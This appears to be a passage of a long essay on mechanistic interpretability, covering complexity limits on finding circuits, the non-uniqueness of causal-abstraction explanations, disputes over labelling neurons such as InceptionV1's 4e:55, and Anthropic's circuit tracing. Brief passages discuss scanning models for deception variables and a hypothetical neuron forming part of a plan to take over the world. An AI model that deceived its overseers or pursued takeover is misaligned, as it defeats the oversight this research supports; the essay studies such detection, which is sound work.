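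An NP-hard problem can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs often solve it very efficiently, although some practical cases still take exponential time, according to lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams and Williams (*Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, 2024). Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating circuit searches for given inputs into SAT and solving them with the same programs.

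Their theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the output exactly, and don't settle whether tolerating small differences would make the search easier. They apply only to explanations that pick out a set of neurons. The account of the rising and falling sum doesn't do this, so the theorems don't establish how hard it is to find.

NP-hardness doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. For about 25 years, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for that. It held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time, so each added variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. For a million variables, that reduces the exponent by a factor of only about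 four, so the algorithm has little practical use. The refutation matters more for theory, because every lower bound that assumed ETH has lost its support. That would include any ETH-based claim that finding a circuit must take time exponential in the number of neurons. Hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

The NP-hardness results still hold because they assume only that P ≠ NP. The new algorithm does not settle that question because it is still slower than polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains. The results on shallow networks also assume a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that some searches stay hard even when the solution sought is small. *The Computational Complexity*, an article written long before the refutation, describes close connections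 between ETH and the theory behind this conjecture. ETH would have implied the conjecture, so refuting ETH removes one argument for it but does not disprove it.

### Length, cost and meaning

These limits give critics of formal explanation no evidence that meaning lies outside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal activity that carries information, from its content, what that activity is about. Kolmogorov complexity and the difficulty of finding circuits depend only on the network's numbers and connections, not on content. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 in the XOR network, for example, changes neither the length of its shortest program nor the difficulty of finding its smallest circuit.

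A theorem that holds under both readings gives no reason to prefer one, and it cannot show whether either reading existed before people used the network. Someone who thinks that use constitutes meaning should still think so when a network has an exact explanation ten lines long. If nobody can compress a network, a formalist can still maintain that its behaviour has a definite explanation that is too long to read.

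## Whether a network has one correct explanation

People who say that a network has a definite explanation, even one too long to read, usually assume that it has only one. Researchers can test this assumption on small networks by listing candidate algorithms and counting how many meet a standard for describing what happens inside the network. A common standard is causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network if changing something inside the network has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm.

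### Swapping states between two inputs

The XOR network is small enough to test by hand. Its middle neurons are h₁, which outputs the sum of the inputs, and h₂, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are on. The network outputs h₁ − 2h₂. The candidate algorithm is "at least one, but not both". It has two yes/no variables, A for "at least one input is on" and B for "both inputs are on", and it outputs 1 if A is yes and B is no. The test also requires a map from the network's states to these variables. In this map, A is yes whenever h₁ is above zero, and B is yes whenever h₂ is above zero.

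To test the steps as well as the outputs, a researcher can run the network on two inputs and copy part of its state from one run into the other. This is called an interchange intervention. For the input (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. For (1, 1), h₂ is 1. Copying this h₂ into the first run gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1. In the algorithm, the same swap leaves A at yes and changes B from no to yes, so the output changes from 1 to 0.

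Whether −1 agrees with 0 depends on how one reads the output. They agree if outputs below one half count as 0 and the rest as 1. The table lists every combination of h₁ and h₂ that a swap can produce. It also includes a rival algorithm that subtracts twice the carry from the total of the inputs.

| h₁ | h₂ | Network | "At least one, but not both" | "Total minus twice the carry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
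| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

h₁ and h₂ can each come from any of the four inputs, so there are 16 possible swaps, some of which lead to the same row. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If outputs must match exactly, the adding algorithm scores 16 out of 16 and "at least one, but not both" scores 10. With the looser reading, both score 16. Researchers normally use something like the looser reading, because they compare the network's top-scoring answer with the algorithm's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard. It compares the intermediate values themselves, which is why "one or the other, but not both" failed it on this network.

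In larger networks, a variable may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which redescribes a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing information. For two neurons with activations a and b, the new coordinates might be a + b and a − b. The researcher swaps one new coordinate and translates the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and others, automatically adjusts the map so that, across many swaps, the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on fresh swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness and credits the search method with making such tests practical for large language models.

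### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two middle layers of three neurons each, then looked for explanations in two ways. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the tests an explanation had to pass, so that differences in purpose or level of detail could not account for any disagreement.

Their circuit-first search tried every subset of neurons and connections, running each as its own network. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they then looked for interpretations, which assign each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, and any in which several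 neurons together make up one gate.

The algorithm-first search started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables under every swap. The search covered two of the 56 XOR algorithms that a network of this depth could implement. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

The toy network suggests why there are so many interpretations. Its neuron h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it an "at least one" neuron, while a cut between 1 and 2 makes it a "both" neuron. The second cut fails in this network because h₂ already signals "both", so the output could not distinguish one input from none. A network with six middle neurons has many more combinations of cuts, and more of them produce the right answer.

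Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on networks trained on various logic gates. As each middle layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

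It is harder to say what would happen in a large model. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a network that has to do more may have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these, combined with the intact earlier layers, gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

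The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could contain two copies of it. Two circuits can also both be sufficient without contradicting each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups all alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. With that grouping, 159 mappings of two algorithms might amount to only two interpretations, though the network would still not have a unique one.

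### A map for any algorithm

Those searches assigned each gate to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any network can then be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
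2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, one neuron for each, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

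The proof builds the map layer by layer. Only countably many activation patterns can arise in a layer from actual inputs, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each pattern its own code number in every coordinate. Anyone who knew the code could identify the pattern from a single coordinate and work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

A swap then mixes code numbers from different inputs. Suppose one input has the code (0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.2, 0.2). Swapping the second coordinate gives (0.1, 0.2), which no actual input produces, so the map can translate it back into any unused pattern of activations. If the algorithm's answer after this swap is "yes", the map can translate the mixed code into a pattern for which the network outputs "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such patterns exist, and there are enough of them to give every mixture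 its own. The algorithm and network therefore agree on every swap, but only because the map contains the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that the map fits the known cases without capturing a regularity that would extend to others.

The hand-built XOR network violates the second assumption because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. No map can find a variable in its middle layer for "only the first input is on", although one of the trained networks Yang and colleagues described has a neuron for that. The assumptions are more plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost always satisfy the second one before training, if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so this proof does not establish that anyone could find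 such a map in practice.

### Aligning a language model that has learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. In one experiment, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If a swap changes this variable, the answer should change to the other name.

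They trained three kinds of maps. The simplest swapped individual neurons. Linear maps could also mix neurons by rotating or reflecting the coordinates. Non-linear maps were neural networks in which every step was reversible. With non-linear maps, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, but a linear map came close only when the model was fully trained.

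These scores came from sentences that were not in the map's training data, although the names in them were. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with new names, no map worked for the random version. For the trained version, a non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear one did fairly well. So the map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names, while the trained model contained something more general that a map could find.

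Training can also fail to find a map that the theorem guarantees exists. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm copies the first vector and then works out the answer. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for it.

### Can a rock compute?

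Philosophers knew a version of this problem before modern neural networks existed. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that on a naive view of computation, almost any object computes almost anything. Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P, and a rock warming in the sun passes through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures P and the second Q, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The argument resembles Saul Kripke's puzzle about which rule a person is following, but it concerns physical processes rather than meaning.

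The usual reply is that a computer's earlier states must cause its later ones, and that given a different input, it would have to go through the states the program prescribes for that input. The labels for the rock cover only the one sequence of states it passed through that morning. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers had presumed that such demanding constraints would defeat the argument.

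Interchange interventions test such causal and counterfactual claims, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the old argument. It shows that the usual reply is not enough if the labels can be arbitrarily complicated. But the theorem is also narrower than the old argument, because it covers only networks and algorithms that solve the task. It does not apply to a rock, which doesn't give the right answers.

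### Ruling out the bad maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This would exclude the lookup table in the proof, and in the experiments linear maps tracked what the model had learned much more closely than non-linear ones did. The restriction also suits how networks work, since the weighted sums in the next layer can pick up a linear pattern directly.

But this doesn't show that networks use only linear patterns. Sutter and colleagues point to research in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They also consider it circular to test whether patterns are linear with a method that assumes they are. Their results inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, but they could not justify this formally.

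Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they may connect causally unrelated directions in a network, and gives examples from grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in that work were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting explanations to linear maps would not leave a single explanation either, because Méloux and colleagues found many without mixing neurons. Researchers also choose to count only what the next layer can read in one step, although how that layer reads its inputs is a fact about the network.

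Another option is to prefer simpler explanations. If the length of the map counts towards the length of the explanation, a map that stores an answer for every swap makes the explanation very long. This would remove the worst cases, but researchers still have to decide what to count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and its Kolmogorov complexity, and note that these measures may rank explanations differently. Simplicity alone would also favour an explanation with a single variable that does everything. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows that such an explanation is always available.

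Simplicity therefore has to be weighed against accuracy. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria does so with the formula

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that an explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise this value. The formula sets an exchange rate between accuracy and complexity, but someone still has to choose the measure k. It also doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since several quite different explanations can each be better than all their close neighbours. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they ask whether one extra neuron is really a reason to dismiss a completely different account.

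Researchers have less choice about whether an explanation works on new inputs. They couldn't decide, for example, that the map for the random Pythia model would work on new names. But they do choose which inputs count as new, and in that experiment the choice changed the conclusion. The random model appeared to implement the algorithm when tested on new sentences with familiar names, but tests with new names showed that it didn't.

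New predictions can also distinguish between explanations that had seemed equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two published accounts that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for how the same network combined permutations. Wu and colleagues obtained better bounds from their own explanation of such networks, which is some evidence that researchers can resolve such disagreements. If a network has only four possible inputs, there may be no new ones to try. More detailed interventions can still help, as when exact outputs distinguished adding from "at least one, but not both".

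### The view that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises well already contains an explanation for researchers to extract. They call this the "ur-explanation" and define it as the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour on a range of inputs, in terms of the structures the network has learned. On their view, a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, and if rival accounts pass today's tests, this shows only that the tests are too weak.

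Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this by adapting the "no miracles" argument, which Putnam and others used to defend scientific theories. If a theory about electrons makes many accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Similarly, they argue, networks predict new data so well that their internal structures must correspond at least roughly to structures in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an account correctly predicts the activations in layer after layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a miracle if the account bore no resemblance to the ur-explanation.

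This is a good argument that successful explanations capture something in the network. The map's success on new names would be hard to explain if it captured nothing in the trained Pythia model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the correct explanation is unique, but the argument is much weaker support for that claim. Two different accounts can both succeed without a miracle. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

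Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter than the tests that so many explanations passed, because it compares activations at every layer. But the account that matches the activations best is the full trace of the arithmetic, which they reject as a good explanation, so they need another criterion for how much detail to leave out. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Their ur-explanation might determine how much detail to include if a network had a single natural level of detail, but the no-miracles argument doesn't show that it has one.

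### When explanations conflict

The evidence so far supports a modest form of interpreter-dependence. Several explanations are often consistent with the weights and the usual tests, and the choice among them depends partly on the interpreter's standards. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions behind each of the main methods and argues that researchers should disclose them. One assumption behind causal abstraction is that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under interventions. Once researchers have specified the algorithm, the permitted maps, the inputs and how to read the output, the score depends only on the network.

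There can still be a fact about how a network works, because many of the surviving explanations are compatible. In the XOR network, h₁ is the sum of the inputs, which implies that it is above zero exactly when at least one input is on. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, which involves the opening and closing of ion channels. They reject the assumption that a network must have one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

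Differences in level of detail can't account for every rival explanation, because Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed and still found rivals. But even some of those rivals may describe different aspects of the same activations. The same neuron can represent "at least one" or "both", depending on where its range of activations is divided. These descriptions conflict only if each is paired with the further claim that the rest of the network uses only that division, which more interventions could test. If no possible intervention could distinguish two accounts, it would be unclear what disagreement remained between them.

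None of this counts against the possibility of a full formal explanation, which doesn't have to be unique. It also doesn't support constitution by use, because the networks in these experiments had no users beyond the researchers, and whether an explanation passed a test did not depend on what anyone did with the network.

Non-uniqueness matters more when a researcher wants to draw a conclusion from one part of an explanation, as in the scan for deception that Amodei hopes for. If one account of a model had a variable for deception and another, equally successful account had none, the first account alone would not support a conclusion about deception. The researcher would need to show that the two accounts were compatible, or find an intervention for which they predicted different results.

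## How the parts of a network are given names

A researcher who found a variable in a model that seemed to track deception would still have to justify calling it "deception". Causal abstraction can show that the variable has the right effects when researchers swap its value, but someone has to decide whether the word fits. Naming was easy in the XOR network because it had only four possible inputs. Large models can take in far too many different texts or images to check them all, so researchers have to work out names from samples.

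### From examples to a label

To name a neuron, researchers usually start by running a large collection of texts or images through the network and saving the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. A person or a language model looks for what these examples have in common and writes a short description. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. They can also intervene by switching the neuron off or raising its activation, then check whether the output changes as the description implies.

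Even the XOR network shows why a label needs testing. Its neuron h₁ outputs the sum of the two inputs, so (1, 1) activates it most. Someone who looked only at that input would call h₁ the "both" neuron. The label fails the prediction test because h₁ is also active when only one input is on. It also fails the intervention test because holding h₁ at zero changes the output for (0, 1) and (1, 0) from 1 to 0, even though "both" is false for these inputs.

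In 2023, OpenAI automated the labelling and the prediction test for GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4, a much stronger model, read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description of the neuron. Given only this description, it then guessed the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word) in further passages. The score measured how closely the guesses rose and fell with the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

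### A neuron for cats and cars

A well-known disputed label belongs to neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described the neuron in *Zoom In*, their 2020 introduction to the study of circuits. They examined photographs that activated it and generated other images by computer to activate it as strongly as possible. The generated images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. *Zoom In* therefore rejected the idea that the neuron responded to something subtle that cats and cars have in common. Introductions to the field repeated this conclusion, including AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, which says the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

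A neuron that appears to respond to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts that rarely interfere with each other. If so, we can learn little about how the network works from what a neuron responds to. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

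They turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to redescribe the first one's activity as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, each d is a fixed pattern across that layer, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more features than neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so almost all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers then label the features as they would label neurons, with the drawback that they are now describing an approximation of the network.

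In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour had been a mistake. The essay redescribed 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

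*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes at length a passage in which Cammarata recalls opening a grid of images seen hundreds of times before, wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might show, and finding the answer obvious. The weights of InceptionV1 had not changed. Cammarata concludes that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron."

The neuron fires for pool tables, which fit "V shape" but not "cats and cars". This is evidence for "V shape" whoever is interpreting the neuron. The experts' change of name therefore seems to be weaker evidence for interpreter-dependence than it first looks, even though the neuron itself stayed the same. In the XOR network, by contrast, "both" and "carry" fit h₂ equally well.

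The new label also has weaknesses. *Zoom In* also listed furry legs, which are less obviously V-shaped, and a determined interpreter could find a V in a great many photographs. In a stricter test, people who had never seen the neuron's activations would rank new images by how V-shaped they are, and their ranking would be compared with the neuron's. The label "V shape" describes what activates the neuron but doesn't settle what the network uses it for, since later layers may still use it as evidence of a cat or a car.

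### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata started the OpenAI labelling project, which by its loosest measure found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, or about 5,200 of 307,200. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error on 500 neurons is about four percentage points, so sampling chance cannot explain the gap.

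Much of the gap between 1.7% and 70% may come from the use of different standards. The 1.7% were neurons whose machine-written descriptions scored above 0.7 in the guessing test, while the 70% are neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily meet the second standard and fail the first if GPT-4 described it poorly or if its weaker activations followed no pattern that anyone could put into words.

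The figure that drew most attention comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. The poles are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent language models calculate

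a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two separate weighted sums of the inputs and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. Since u may have either sign, the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Counting the poles separately makes it easier to find a single job, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles.

The percentage also depends on whether one includes weak activations. One neuron, for example, activates strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people around him. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the number varies with such thresholds and with what one views as "one thing", and treats it as a rough indication. thezvi warns that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

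Some of the extra functions that neurons appeared to have turned out to be measurement errors. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it only covered the preceding text. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr" when decoded. Most of the remaining cases are examples of what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from existing ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

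Whether that neuron has one job or several depends partly on definition, but its history does not. Cammarata's experiments on image models are also hard to explain if interpretability depends entirely on the observer. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. Cammarata still judged what counted as interpretable, but the very different results for the two networks suggest that the networks themselves differed.

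### Testing the labels

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Such a model divides its neurons into many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. Tigges and colleagues accept that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, so they sorted each neuron's activations by the computation they served, tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

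AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one test, a second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This was an easy test, because the alternative was random text. Even a description as loose as "American places" would do well at telling passages about Colorado from random ones.

The other tests are more demanding. In a simulation, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible substitution of this kind would have repaired. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured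 what the neurons were most sensitive to, which a list of what the strongest examples had in common could have missed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question from the other end. They asked what a neuron contributes once it fires. Within a language model, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. A neuron with activation a adds

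a × w

to this stream, where w is a list of weights that training has fixed. However varied the neuron's triggers are, it can only ever add more or less of w, or subtract it. Shone and Dunlap worked out which words each contribution favoured, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

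One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It adds the name "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is a clear example of polysemanticity if judged by its triggers, but it has a single function if judged by its output. An automated description based on its triggers does not mention John.

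Both labels can be true, so someone has to choose between them. "John" would help a researcher studying how the model completes a sentence, but it would be little use to one looking for signs that the model was discussing password cracking, because the same contribution appears in discussions of the Bible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs. Adding these neurons' outputs to a model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

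### More neurons in larger models

Readable neurons would be most useful if only a few of them mattered at a time. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the experts chosen for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token in 23 other open models if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The table gives the results for models without experts.

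| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rises because the total grows faster than the share falls. The 7.8% for Goodfire's model also leaves out an additional block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

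These measurements limit what good labels could achieve. If 286,000 neurons contribute to the choice of a single token, an explanation with a perfect label for each would still be far too long for anyone to read. The measurements don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai has yet to test that claim and plans a separate labelling study.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that labels for neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects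 might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

The XOR network has a milder version of the problem in this fanciful example. "At least one" and "both" are good names for h₁ and h₂, but they do not show that the network subtracts twice h₂ from h₁. Cammarata would not deny that connections matter, and hopes that each explained neuron will make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword. Nanda argues that the labels alone do not explain what the network does.

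### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is meant to show how labelled parts of a network work together. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The answer alone does not show whether the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

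The researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using a small number of active features. In this version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention heads. On its own, a replacement model of this kind predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

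To study one prompt, the researchers therefore corrected the replacement model. For each layer and each position in the text, they added an error term e:

m = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here m is the real neurons' output, the f's and d's are the transcoder's features, and e is whatever the features leave out. The replacement model also reuses the attention patterns from the original run. With these corrections, it gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because e would make up the difference however bad they were. The error terms have no labels, so where they are large, much of the computation remains unexplained. The method also cannot explain why the attention heads attended to what they did.

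With the attention patterns fixed, researchers can directly calculate the effect of one feature on another. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then removes the weakest contributors. The result, called an attribution graph, still has too many features to read comfortably, so researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

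In the graph for this prompt, a supernode called "Dallas" feeds one called "Texas". The word "capital" activates a third supernode, "say a capital", which together with "Texas" activates "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", so a memorised link seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and replaced them with features from a prompt about Oakland, California. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". For places that are not American states, they sometimes had to add the new features more strongly to change the answer. This suggests that such places fit less well into this part of the circuit, a result that no one could have produced by choosing names.

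This is one of the method's successes. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. That share depends partly on what the researchers counted as insight, and someone with a stricter standard would have reported a smaller share for the same graphs.

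However, the "Texas" step does not seem to depend on the transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for the same kind of question through a model's own neurons, without training a second network. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by steering those neurons. Two methods that divide a model up differently both found an intermediate step for the state, so the step is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

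### Whose categories are they?

Pafla and colleagues, like Morreale and colleagues, object that researchers mistake their own categories for the model's. The same objection can be made against supernodes, because researchers decide which features belong together, choose an English name for the group and draw it as one box. The finished diagram seems to show the model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin much as a schoolchild would, partly because of how the researchers drew it.

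Another of Anthropic's graphs contains a group called "Michael Jordan". Asked which sport Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". The "Michael Jordan" group activates features called "known answer", which suppress other features that would lead the model to decline to answer. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the model replies that it doesn't know.

Readers interpret the label "Michael Jordan" using everything they know about the man. The features need only respond to text about him and push the model towards answering, and towards "basketball" in particular, to fill their role in the graph. "Basketball stars of the 1990s" might describe some of them just as well. The example doesn't require the model to represent a person rather than a cluster of words that tend to occur together. The objection is therefore correct that the box doesn't prove the model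 has the same concept of Jordan as the reader.

The view that researchers just project names onto numbers is less convincing as an account of the whole graph. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in a question about Batkin that the model had declined to answer, the model answered that he plays chess. This would be hard to explain if "known answer" were only a projection. Another name, such as "don't refuse", might predict the same result, but a name like "sports vocabulary" would not.

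Researchers also find categories they probably didn't have in mind beforehand. One neuron that Cammarata describes, in a passage thezvi quotes, tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The description still relies on the interpreters' own words for human feelings, but the way the neuron groups texts seems to have surprised them.

### Meaningful labels for random networks

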